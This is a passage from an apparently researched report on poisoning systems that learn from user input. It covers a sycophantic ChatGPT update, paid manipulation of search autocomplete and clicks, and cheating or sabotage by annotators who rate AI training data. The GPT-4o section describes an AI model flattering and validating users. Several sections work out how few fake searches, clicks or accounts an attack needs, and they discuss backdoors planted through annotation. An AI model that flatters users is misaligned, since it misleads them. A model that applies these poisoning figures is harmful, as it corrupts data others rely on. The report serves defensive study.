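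In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' votes put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the votes have 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.7 points. If the developer raises the votes' share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, so the model's behaviour changes even though users vote the same way.

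Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed this, and later called the decision wrong. It also said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, however, the New York Times found that the team responsible for the model's tone did call the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers preferred it because users came back more often.

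The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the harm while they prepared to restore the old version. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

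Since no one attacked the model, the episode is only indirect evidence about poisoning. It does show that a broad change in behaviour can pass both automated tests and a user trial. It is less clear how much the votes contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither of its posts compares the update with a version trained without the new signal.

The episode also doesn't show what a small group could do. The votes pushed the model towards flattery because many users like agreeable answers, and an attacker with an unpopular aim wouldn't have those users' votes. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in a thousand of them voted in a given week, 500 dishonest accounts would be 0.1% of the voters. However, people noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in all sorts of conversations, whereas few would have come across a single false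 fact.

### What the record leaves out

| Case | Known contributions | Effect on the system | Duration | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | At least four large waves of false reports | Unknown | Unknown | Google's own monitoring |
| Webmail provider, 2011 study | 1.1 million suspect accounts | Spam labelled as legitimate | Unknown | Researchers' analysis of four months of votes |
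| Microsoft antivirus, March 2013 | About 300 crafted files | Three harmless programs blocked | Corrected within eight hours | Blocked programs on customers' computers |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Many samples, number unknown | False labels; effect on detectors unknown | Unknown | Unusual rise in reports |
| Bing, August 2016 | Unknown; the rule required over 1,000 people | Wrong translation, cause unproven | Fixed within hours of discovery | Complaints on social media |
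| GPT-4o, April 2025 (no attacker) | Ordinary users' votes, number unknown | Excessive flattery | About five days | Usage data and users' complaints |

An attack appears in a table like this only if somebody notices it and publishes an account. A blocked printer or an insulting translation soon brings complaints. But if a spam filter let through slightly more of one sender's mail, users would probably just delete it, and the operator might never look for a cause.

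Some attacks remained hidden for a time. Ramachandran and colleagues say that existing detection methods could not find vote gaming, so the provider may have been counting false votes long before the researchers examined its data. Even an operator that knows what to look for may be unable to tell whether an attack happened. After Microsoft learned of the weakness in its signatures, it searched three months of records for signs of exploitation. Batchelder and Jia report that the search found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

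Failed attacks are also missing from the published cases, because a few false votes that change nothing look much like honest mistakes. We therefore cannot calculate a success rate from these cases. The attack sizes they report are also a poor guide to the minimum an attacker needs, since large campaigns are easier to detect than small ones.

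## Search autocomplete and ranking under fake queries and clicks

Search engines suggest ways to complete a query as someone types it. They learn most of these suggestions from past searches, so anyone who runs a search contributes to them. A company that wants its name to appear among the suggestions can pay people to search for it.

Search engines show their suggestions to everyone, so outsiders can look for manipulation that no victim has reported. In *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues collected 114 million suggestions in early 2017 and estimated that at least 0.48% of Google's resulted from manipulation. Search engines also use clicks to help rank results, but there is much less public evidence about fake clicks than about fake queries.

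### How autocomplete learns from searches

A search company keeps a query log, which records what people searched for and when. *A deeper look at autosuggest* (Gulli, 2013) describes how Bing turned its log into suggestions when Gulli managed the feature's development. Bing stored past queries in a tree in which each step added one letter, so "amex" and "america" were both candidates once a user had typed "ame". The program ranked candidates by how fresh they were, how many users had submitted them, how often users had picked them from the menu, and several hundred other signals. Other programs checked for spam and offensive content.

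A query that suddenly became popular entered Bing's tree within 5 to 15 minutes, far quicker than Cursor's five-hour training cycle. Fast updates help people searching for breaking news, but they leave the operator little time to check whether the sudden interest is real.

Google's method is broadly similar. Google says it looks for common queries that match what the person has typed, and also considers language, location, rising interest in a topic and the person's past searches. Someone in California who types "driving test" sees different suggestions from someone in Ontario. Google also predicts some words and phrases from patterns in text across the web, so not every suggestion is a query that somebody entered in full.

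Searchers write the whole text of their queries, unlike people who click a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. People can also search without logging in. The company then has to tell them apart by weaker signs, such as their internet address or a cookie, a small identifier stored in the browser.

Once a suggestion appears in the menu, some people choose it because it is there. Those choices enter the search log and make the suggestion look more popular, which *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) describes as a destructive feedback loop. An attacker might therefore have to pay for only the first few weeks of searches, because ordinary users would then unknowingly keep the suggestion in place.

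### Why rare searches are cheaper to manipulate

Suppose a search engine ranks suggestions by how many different people searched for them in the past 30 days. In the small town of Millbrook, 30 people searched for "garden sheds Millbrook prices" and nobody searched for "garden sheds Millbrook Acme". If Acme, a shed company, gets 31 people to search for the phrase with its name, that phrase will rank above the genuine suggestion when someone types "garden sheds Millbrook".

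Acme needs fewer people if the engine gives more weight to recent searches. Suppose the engine counts searches from the last ten days twice, and the 30 honest searches were spread evenly over the month. The ten recent ones count for 20 and the other 20 count once each, for a total of 40. Acme can put all its fake searches into the last ten days, so it needs only 21 people to reach a total of 42.

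The same attack on a common search would take many more people. If 300,000 people had searched for the honest phrase, Acme would need 200,001 under the same rule. It would need fewer if the engine ranked suggestions separately for each region. In a region with 1% of those searchers, Acme would need 2,001 people to come first.

Real systems use many more signals than this, but Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) make the same point about rare searches in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, drawing on their experience at Microsoft. They write that coordinated queries can directly change the suggestions for a chosen prefix (the text typed so far), and that this is worse for rare prefixes because they lack competing queries. Such gaps are one kind of "data void", a topic with few searches and little reliable material. Misspellings also create data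 voids, because few people make exactly the same mistake.

In Hiemstra's experiment, longer queries had fewer competing suggestions. He built an autocomplete system from 3.3 million different queries in a 2006 AOL search log and tested it on 952 later queries. The system always had ten suggestions after one letter, but an average of 8.15 after one word and only 3.30 after three. An attacker who targets a long phrase may therefore find empty places in the menu and not need to displace other suggestions. A modern search engine has far more queries to draw on, so these numbers would be higher today, but long phrases would still have fewer competitors than short ones.

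### How promotion services fake interest

Wang and colleagues contacted several companies that sell places in autocomplete menus and bought from one of them. They found that the companies used different ways of producing searches:

- Some hire people in many places to search by hand. A customer who wants to appear in one city can ask for searchers from that city.
- Seopmb, a Chinese tool, runs searches automatically in its customers' own browsers. Customers pay with points, which they can buy or earn by running searches for one another.
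- iXiala, another Chinese service, gives website owners a short script to add to their pages. When anyone visits such a page, hidden frames in it send searches from that visitor's browser.

The researchers found about 10,000 websites that carried iXiala's script. Visitors to these sites were real people with ordinary browsers and internet addresses, and they did not know they were sending searches. A limit on searches per person would do little against this method, because each visitor needs to send only a few.

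### Finding manipulation without the query logs

A search company can look for these campaigns in its own logs. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study that used Yahoo's logs to link users to their queries and find groups promoting the same phrases. The study covered only about 3,000 search terms and relied partly on cookies to identify the promoters. People outside the search companies rarely have such logs.

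Wang and colleagues' tool, Sacabuche, examines only the suggestions and the search results they lead to. It relies on the fact that faking searches is much easier than filling many reputable websites with material about an obscure product. A manipulated suggestion may therefore look popular in the menu even though the product barely appears in the ordinary search results.

The researchers trained the tool, which works in stages, on 150 manipulated suggestions and 300 legitimate ones. Promotion companies had posted the manipulated suggestions online to advertise their work, and the researchers checked them by hand.

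First, it collects suggestions through the autocomplete interfaces of Google, Bing and Yahoo. The researchers started from about a million popular search phrases, plus several hundred about gambling and medicines. They fed the suggestions back in as new searches to find more.

Next, the tool compares the words in each suggestion with what the user typed. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. The tool treats a suggestion as suspicious if it contains a rare word or one that has little to do with the rest. This stage reduced 114 million suggestions to about one million.

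The tool then runs those remaining suggestions through the search engine. It compares the top 20 results for the typed phrase alone with the top 20 for the full suggestion. One of its measures, called rank-biased overlap, is calculated as follows:

similarity = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is 1 if both lists have the same website in first place and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of websites in the first two places that the lists have in common, A₃ is the share for the first three places, and so on. The researchers set p to 0.9, which gives A₁ a weight of 0.1, A₂ 0.09 and A₃ 0.081, so agreement near the top of the lists matters most. The average similarity was 0.33 for legitimate suggestions and 0.08 for manipulated ones. The tool also uses the number of results, the popularity of the websites, and whether the suggested words appear in the titles of the original results.

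For example, someone who typed "online backup free download" saw suggestions for two products, Norton and Strongvault. The word check marked both as suspicious because neither name is obviously about backups. But Norton appeared often in the top 20 results for the typed phrase, while Strongvault did not appear in the top 100. The tool therefore cleared Norton and flagged Strongvault, which turned out to install adware and take control of the user's browser.

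### How accurate the tool was

On the labelled examples, 96.23% of the suggestions that Sacabuche flagged were manipulated, and it found 95.63% of the manipulated ones. These figures are less informative than they look, because a third of the examples were manipulated, whereas few real suggestions are. The figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 2% of the legitimate examples. At that rate, it would have flagged more than two million legitimate suggestions among the 114 million. It flagged only about 460,000 in total, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the legitimate ones.

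The researchers also checked about 1,000 results from the large collection by hand and estimated the tool's precision there at 95.4%. If that estimate is right, about 21,000 of the 460,000 flagged items were flagged by mistake.

However, the people doing this check could not see who had sent the searches. They looked for products too obscure to appear in the results for the typed phrase, and for results that did not fit what the user wanted. The tool relies on much the same signs, so both could make the same mistake. For example, both might classify a small shop that had become popular in its own town as a paid promotion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily verify that the flagged suggestions were manipulations, and that they counted these suggestions because they shared the signs of confirmed cases.

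Their figure of 0.48% for Google is therefore an estimate of how many suggestions look like known promotions. The estimates were 0.37% for Bing and 0.2% for Yahoo. The true numbers could be lower if many obscure products had genuine followings. They could also be higher, because the tool was trained on advertisements and would probably miss promotions of rumours or political slogans.

### What the manipulated suggestions promoted

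Wang and colleagues report about 383,000 manipulated suggestions linked to 257,000 typed phrases. Many promoted ordinary businesses such as lawyers and web-hosting companies. One hosting company's suggestion appeared for 123 phrases. The researchers say at least 20% of cases involved underground advertising, including gambling and malware.

Manipulated suggestions were most common for loans, at 4.13% by the researchers' measure, compared with 0.48% for travel. Google had banned advertisements for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans repaid from the borrower's next wages. Lenders could still reach the same people by placing their web addresses in the autocomplete menu. The researchers found manipulated suggestions for 536 typed phrases about payday loans.

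Manipulated suggestions often held prominent positions. On Google, 16.6% of them were among the top three suggestions, and on Yahoo the figure was 29.1%.

Manipulated suggestions stayed on Google for an average of 34 days, and legitimate ones for 63. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers watched only from 9 February to 9 May 2017, and some suggestions had appeared before then or remained afterward. The manipulated suggestions may have disappeared because Google removed them or because the customers stopped paying.

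### A test purchase

The study's most useful evidence on the size of an attack comes from a test in which the researchers paid a US company to promote a phrase on Google, and set up a website to record the visitors it sent. The company's workers searched for the phrase, clicked on the researchers' website and then clicked another link there.

The website recorded visits from 102 different computers or phones in 78 locations, at an average of 5.4 a day. That is about 160 visits in a month, or between one and two for each device. Within a month, the phrase was first in the autocomplete menu.

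About 100 people were therefore apparently enough to change what a search engine with a vast number of users showed to others. But the researchers tried only one phrase, did not compare it with a similar phrase that they left alone, and did not report how many honest searches competed with it. They also assumed that most visitors from Google worked for the company, and some workers may have searched without visiting the website. Still, an obscure phrase would be unlikely to rise to first place in the same month without help.

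The test measured only the suggestion's position. The workers' clicks might also have moved the website up in the search results, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

### What the services charged and earned

The US companies quoted prices from $370 a month to a fixed $2,500, and said a suggestion would appear in one to three months. The Chinese services charged $1 to $20 a day. iXiala promised results in 3 to 15 days, mostly on Chinese search engines and shopping sites. These are advertised prices and times, and the researchers confirmed only that one US company delivered what it had promised, at the fast end of its range.

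Earnings are harder to establish. iXiala told the researchers that it was promoting 465,000 suggestions and taking in $569,000 a week, of which it paid $54,000 to its operators. That is about $1.22 per suggestion per week, although its lowest advertised price was $2 a day. Either most customers paid far less than the advertised price, or most promotions ran for less than a day, or one of the figures is wrong. As a seller of promotion, iXiala also had a reason to exaggerate how many customers it had.

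The researchers estimated the customer's side as well. A manipulated suggestion received an average of 584 searches a month. They assumed that 71.3% of those searches led to a click and valued each click at $0.23, which gives about $95 a month:

584 × 0.713 × $0.23 ≈ $95

The $0.23 is an average price per click for these search phrases, so the estimate is roughly what the same traffic would cost as advertising. At $370 a month, the average customer would have lost money. A lawyer or lender who earns hundreds of dollars from one new client could still make a profit, and so could someone who spreads malware and cannot buy ordinary advertisements.

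### Changing one person's suggestions

Wang and colleagues contrast these services with an earlier attack that needs no crowd because it changes the suggestions for only one person. It uses the search history that companies keep in order to personalise suggestions:

- The victim logs in to a search engine and later visits the attacker's website in the same browser.
- The attacker's page makes the browser send a search request without the victim typing anything.
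- The search engine records the request in the victim's history.
- When the victim next types the start of that phrase, the search engine offers it as a suggestion, usually above the general ones.

In tests of the attack, a single request was enough to plant the phrase on Yahoo and Bing. On ten active Google accounts, two requests planted it in 95% of cases, and three worked every time.

They also tested whether people would follow such a suggestion. They asked 100 volunteers, all students on a security course or employees of a security company, to find a bank's website through a specially built search page. Half of them saw a planted suggestion in which two letters of the bank's name were replaced with Cyrillic lookalikes. Of this half, 26% chose the suggestion and 20% went on to click the link to the fake bank. Nobody reported anything suspicious, even though the volunteers should have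 been more alert than most people.

Wang and colleagues point out that the attack requires the victim to be logged in and to visit a particular website. It also affects only the victim's suggestions. A person's own history is an extreme case of a rare search, since almost no other data competes with the fake request. Search companies could prevent the attack by not adding requests from other websites to a user's history. This should also work against iXiala's hidden frames, but not against people who type the searches themselves.

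### What search companies say they do

Google forbids automated queries without permission in both its spam policies and its terms of service, and says it may remove suggestions that it determines to be spam. It does not explain in these rules how it detects violations. People who are paid to search by hand are especially hard to catch because each search is real.

Most of the other published rules concern the content of a suggestion. Google blocks hateful, violent and sexually explicit suggestions, and those that attach disparaging terms to a named person or take a position for or against a politician. These rules make it harder to use fake searches to insult someone, but the name of an obscure shed company breaks none of them. A more relevant protection covers rumours after major news events, when Google says its systems hold back a suggestion if the search is unlikely to return much reliable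 content. Sacabuche recognised Strongvault in a similar way.

Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft describe a similar mixture of methods: block lists, templates for common insults, machine-learning filters, user reports, and teams that search for bad suggestions before the public finds them. They also describe an "N-strike rule", under which the search engine shows no suggestions for a prefix if several of the top candidates are unacceptable. Without this rule, an attacker who had prepared many versions of an insult could wait for the next one to replace the one removed.

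Even a company with full access to the search logs may be unable to tell a coordinated campaign from real public feeling. Hazen and colleagues compared searches for two polarising American public figures over 18 months. Insulting searches often rose sharply after negative news and sometimes outnumbered neutral ones. The researchers write that it is often unclear whether an insult comes from coordinated trolling or from many people who dislike the person.

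It is uncertain how common manipulation is now. *Google Explains How Autocomplete Predictions Work*, an article on the search-marketing news site Search Engine Roundtable, states that autocomplete used to be "pretty easy" to manipulate and no longer is. It mentions changes Google made in 2018 to deal with spam and manipulation, but gives no measurements. Wang and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2017, so their results cannot confirm or contradict that claim. They sent a sample of 100 manipulated phrases to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and only Google had replied when they published.

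### Clicks as votes on search results

A search engine must decide which results to put first. A click suggests that a result looked useful, and a quick return to the results page suggests that it was not. Both are implicit votes, because people cast them without meaning to rate anything.

Clicks are a biased measure. People look at the first result more often than the fifth, so the first gets more clicks even if it is no better. Because of this position bias, a search engine that simply rewarded clicks would tend to keep its existing order.

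Suppose 1,000 people search for the same thing. All of them look at result A, which is first, and 100 click on it. Only 200 look as far as result B, which is fifth, and 40 of those click on it. A gets more clicks, but 20% of the people who saw B clicked on it, compared with 10% for A. Since only one person in five saw B, the search engine can correct for the difference by counting each click on B five times. B then has a score of 200, and A has 100.

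This correction is fairer to good results in low positions, but it also helps an attacker. Suppose B is actually a poor result that received ten honest clicks. If the search engine compares plain totals, an attacker needs 91 fake clicks to put B ahead of A. If each click on B counts five times, 11 fake clicks are enough, because 21 clicks give it a score of 105. The correction assumes that few people look at the fifth result, but the attacker's clickers all go straight to it. A cautious operator would cap how much any one click can count.

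### What the Google antitrust case established

Google said little about how it used clicks until the US government took it to court. In *United States v. Google*, the court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising, and in September 2025 it ruled on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

One requirement is that Google share some of its data with qualified competitors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, this includes data on which links users click and how long they hover over them. The court called such data the "raw material" that Google uses to improve search. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a longer passage that also lists whether and how quickly a user clicks back from a page. The court also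 found that Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of user data.

The case establishes that clicks affect Google's search results, but provides much less information about how easily someone could abuse them. The published passages do not give the weight of clicks relative to Google's other signals or describe how Google removes fake ones. A company that sells clicks can truthfully cite the court's findings, but they are not evidence that its clicks affect search results.

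The 13-month period protects the ranking system against short campaigns of fake clicks, whereas autocomplete gives recent searches extra weight. Suppose a search receives 1,000 honest clicks a month and someone adds 500 fake ones in a single month. If the system trained on that month alone, a third of the clicks would be fake. Over 13 months there would be 13,000 honest clicks, and the fake ones would make up less than 4% of the total. However, fake clicks that Google failed to notice could stay in the training data for more than a year.

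### Google's test of Bing in 2011

At least one public experiment has tested whether a few people's clicks can change a search engine's results. Google ran it on Bing, which it suspected of learning from what people clicked on Google's results pages. Google's engineers invented about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", for which neither search engine had useful results. For each query, they made Google show an unrelated web page first.

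Google then gave 20 engineers new laptops with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser and the Bing toolbar, which could send browsing data to Microsoft. The engineers searched Google for the nonsense queries and clicked on the planted pages. Within a couple of weeks, Bing was showing the planted page for seven to nine of the queries.

Google published the results in February 2011 and accused Microsoft of copying. Microsoft replied that it used browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it, as one of more than 1,000 signals. The planted pages had no connection with the queries, so the engineers' behaviour is by far the most likely reason Bing linked them, and this matters more for data poisoning than who was right.

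At most 20 people could therefore create a search result, but only for queries that nobody else used, and more than 90% of their attempts failed. The experiment does not show that 20 people could change the results for an ordinary search, which also depend on many other users' clicks and on Bing's other signals.

### Rankings that keep learning

In online learning to rank, a program shows items in different orders and moves those that attract more clicks towards the top. The number of fake clicks an attacker needs depends heavily on how much information the program already has about an item.

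Suppose a program ranks items by the share of viewers who click on them. The leading item has a rate of 10%. The attacker's item is new, and only two of its first 100 viewers have clicked. Nine fake viewers who all click would bring it to 11 clicks from 109 viewers, just over 10%. If 10,000 people had already viewed the item and 2% had clicked, the attacker would need 889 fake clicks to reach 10%.

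The attacker would also have to keep adding fake clicks. Once the item is at the top, more honest people see it, and only 2% of them click, which lowers the click rate. For every 100 of these people, the attacker has to add about nine more fake clicks to keep the rate at 10%.

An attacker can harm a competitor by searching and then not clicking on its item. If ten of a new item's first 100 viewers clicked, 100 fake viewers who ignore it would halve its click rate to 5%. This may be harder to recover from, because a program that ranks an item low will show it to fewer people, so honest viewers will have fewer chances to correct the mistake. It is also harder to detect, since most real people ignore most results they see.

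### Fake visits and recommendations

Shops and video sites often recommend an item alongside others that the same people have viewed. Wang and colleagues mention previous research on attacks against these co-visitation systems, in which someone fakes visits to a pair of items so that the site recommends one beside the other. They also mention pollution attacks, which use requests from another website to disturb a service's recommendations for one person.

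The number of fake visitors a co-visitation attack needs depends on how the site measures the connection between two products. Suppose a shop shows five recommendations beside a popular camera, and the fifth is a bag that 50 of the camera's viewers have also looked at. If the shop counts shared viewers, an attacker needs 51 fake visitors who look at both the camera and the attacker's product to displace the bag.

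A shop that ranks recommendations by the number of shared viewers will recommend its bestsellers beside almost everything. To avoid this, it might divide that number by the recommended item's total viewers. If 500 people have viewed the bag and 50 of them also viewed the camera, the bag's score is 10%. If the attacker's product has had only 20 viewers, none of whom viewed the camera, three fake visitors who view both products give it a score of 13%, and it replaces the bag. The shop can prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of shared viewers, though a high minimum would exclude legitimate new products too.

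## What is known about dishonest work on annotation platforms

Some workers on annotation platforms cheat, mostly to earn more or finish sooner. They usually do not intend to change a model, but they matter for data poisoning because a saboteur can hide among them and exploit the same weak checks.

### Types of untrustworthy worker

People who post tasks on crowdwork sites often include gold questions, whose answers they already know, to catch inattentive workers. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) examined how much bad work such questions catch. The researchers paid 1,000 people on the crowdwork site CrowdFlower 20 cents each to answer a 34-question survey about themselves and their recent tasks. The survey contained two simple attention checks. The researchers left some of the site's other quality controls off to see how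 people behaved without them.

At least one check caught 432 of the workers. The other 568 passed both, but only 335 of them gave perfect answers to the rest of the survey. Five experts sorted the remaining 665 people by behaviour:

- Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. They made up nearly 60% of the workers who had failed a check.
- Rule breakers gave real answers but ignored instructions, for example by listing fewer than the five keywords requested. They made up about 65% of the workers who had passed the checks but given flawed answers.
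- Smart deceivers followed the required format with meaningless content, such as "one, two, three" as keywords. They were about 13% of the 665.
- "Gold standard preys" answered properly but slipped on a check. They were just over 6%.
- Ineligible workers, about 2.5%, ignored the conditions for taking part.

The groups overlap, since the experts put 166 people in two of them.

Smart deceivers are the closest to a deliberate attacker because they try to avoid detection. They made up more than 20% of the 233 people who passed the checks but gave flawed answers, which is at least 47 people, or about 8% of everyone who passed. A requester who rejected every worker who failed a check would have kept these smart deceivers and lost the gold standard preys, who failed a check but gave mostly usable answers. A minimum completion time would not have helped much either, because smart deceivers took longer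 than fast deceivers, who finished soonest.

Checking workers only at the start would also miss some who give poor answers later. Among workers who passed the checks and began well but then got worse, nearly 60% gave their first poor answer at the fourth open question, where the survey moved on to a second recent task.

Gadiraju and colleagues also gave each worker a "maliciousness" score, the share of open questions that the person answered unacceptably. Half the workers who failed a check scored above 0.8. The name is misleading because, as the researchers acknowledge, the answers alone do not reveal a worker's intentions. They think most of the bad work came from people who wanted easy money.

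These shares come from a 2015 survey that paid workers 20 cents, so they are a poor guide to the specialists who now rate chatbot answers for much higher pay. However, gold questions are hard to write for both kinds of work. The researchers chose a survey because many of its questions have no single right answer, and the same is true when a worker has to say which of two good answers is better.

### The trade in verified accounts

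Annotation companies check a worker's identity before giving them tasks, and then assume that the same person is using the account. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, describes a black market in accounts that have already passed these checks. Most of the advertisements the investigators followed were for accounts at Outlier, part of the large annotation company Scale AI.

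Outlier's pay depends on where a worker lives, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working on an account registered in Europe or North America. Some people buy such an account, while others do the work for its owner and share the pay. One man said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. When the investigators advertised a job on Facebook offering 40% of the pay, six people from Kenya discussed it with them.

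A seller who called himself Rehan offered an account for $70 and said he had one that paid $35 an hour. An investigator sent the $70 and another $30 that Rehan demanded, stopped when he asked for a further $50, and never received an account. At the wage he claimed, a buyer would have recovered the $70 in two hours, which suggests that the price was too low to be real. Another man offered access to an Indian account for $25, but few people want Indian accounts because the pay is low. AlgorithmWatch did not obtain a working account at either asking price.

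A third man, who wanted to open an account in an investigator's name, claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. He had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody verified the number. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If he was telling the truth, one person had controlled 40 apparent contributors.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly and gave no figures. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before seeing any work, that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people.

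Business Insider reporters counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake annotation accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

People who buy accounts do it to earn money, which gives them a reason to do passable work. One of the Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended. But an attacker could use the same market to pose as many independent raters, at a cost that depends on more than the price of an account. Members of a family also sometimes share one account and take turns doing tasks. If a company removes all of that account's work because one person was careless, it will lose honest work too.

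### Spam on a Google project

Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts", in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents about the programme obtained by Inc. magazine contain complaints of widespread "spam", defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

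A former manager who reviewed contributors' work recalled that the team that assigned people once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and that the spammers spammed all of the tasks. There were too few reviewers to catch them all, so many got paid. Scale AI removed some spammers, but some of them came back. The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and a poisoning rate can't be calculated from it without the total number of contributors.

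Scale AI tried removing people by country, telling staff in memos to refuse or remove contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This excludes honest workers along with dishonest ones and gives both a reason to look for an account registered elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch suggests that it met so many Kenyans because Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, had employed many people in Kenya until it closed its business there in March 2024.

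Money is the obvious motive for submitting gibberish. "People made so much money," a former contributor said. The incorrect information is harder to interpret, because the work often required advanced degrees that many contributors lacked, and some of them may have given wrong answers in good faith.

Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". If that is true, the spam never reached Google's models. Landymore wonders whether the spam might explain some of the errors in Google's AI-written search summaries, but he has no evidence for this. Comparing what contributors submitted with what Google received would show whether spam got through, but neither company is reported to have published such a comparison.

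### Contractors who use chatbots

In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that contractors had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using a chatbot to do the work. One worker called this "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This worker said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job, so their motive seems to have been boredom and a wish to save effort.

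Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies reviewers for ChatGPT-related material. Mercor said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It did not say how many people it had removed.

Scale AI and the OpenAI projects handled detection differently. Supervisors on the Google project were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use such tools. They were also told not to explain their suspicions to workers, because the workers would then know what to hide.

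A chatbot's mistakes can harm a dataset more than the same number of careless mistakes by people working alone. Suppose three people rate each answer and the majority rating becomes the label. If two of them secretly use the same chatbot and it gives both the same reply each time, that reply always becomes the label, whatever the third rater chooses. Any bias in the chatbot then passes into the labels, even though none of the raters wants to change the model. IBTimes Australia notes that 404 Media's report does not prove that OpenAI's models became worse.

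### Time limits and low pay

Some poor work results from conditions the companies set. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a labour union and an advocacy group, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of the workers who received an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly had to do tasks without adequate training.

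The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available. A union's contacts may be more dissatisfied than other workers, so the true shares could be lower.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who was working on a project for a leading AI company. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. At $15 an hour, a 20-minute task is worth $5. A worker who needs 30 minutes to read both answers properly might receive nothing, while one who skims them and guesses gets the full $5. Bad ratings then come from haste, and the rater may have been willing to do the job well.

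Workers also have reasons to protest. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed it would replace them personally. But these are opinions, and a worker who resents the technology may still rate its answers honestly.

### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

The only person in these reports who admits to sabotage is the contractor mentioned earlier, who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer. Cox writes that this contractor wanted to "actively sabotage" the training. The contractor also described feeling guilty about the work at first, and told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". This sounds partly like protest, although the contractor made no demand and named no grievance against a particular company. Laziness also played a part, since the contractor at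 other times chose at random without reading.

Simple arithmetic supports the contractor's doubt that the bad ratings mattered much. If 300 people each rated the same number of answers, one person who always chose the worse answer would supply 0.33% of the ratings. Those ratings would also be spread over every subject, because the contractor was not trying to teach the model anything in particular.

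A saboteur who wanted a larger share would need accomplices. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) tried to hire crowdworkers through one task to attack another, and roughly a third were willing. At that rate, an attacker would have to approach about 30 people to recruit ten, and any of the 20 who refused could report the attempt. Specialists on well-paid contracts have more to lose than the workers in that experiment, so fewer of them might agree, but those who did could help one another pass gold questions.

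### Whether annotators have planted targeted changes

None of these surveys, investigations or leaked documents describes an annotator who planted a targeted change or a backdoor in a commercial model. Most of the dishonest workers they describe had no reason to try. Spammers want to be paid for as little effort as possible, and planting a backdoor takes planning and, usually, a task that lets the worker write the prompt.

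This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. People who know about such a case may be afraid to talk about it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain of restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press, and Victoria withheld her name because of her contract. An annotation company would also have little to gain from telling customers that one of its workers had tampered with their data.

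The company itself might not know if a worker gave wrong answers on purpose. The checks in these reports mostly look for chatbot use, false identities and obvious spam. If a reviewer did notice a run of wrong answers on one subject, the company would probably remove the worker for poor quality without finding out why the answers were wrong.

If 20 annotators had planted backdoors and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public. If each case had a 50% chance, that figure would fall to about one in a million. The strength of the evidence from the lack of public cases therefore depends on how likely discovery is, which nobody has measured.

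Annotation companies are in a better position to look for poisoning. They could search their stored ratings for workers whose errors cluster on one topic or around one unusual word, and have specialists re-rate a sample of those items. Neither Outlier nor Mercor mentioned such a search in its statement.

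## Experiments with malicious and colluding labellers

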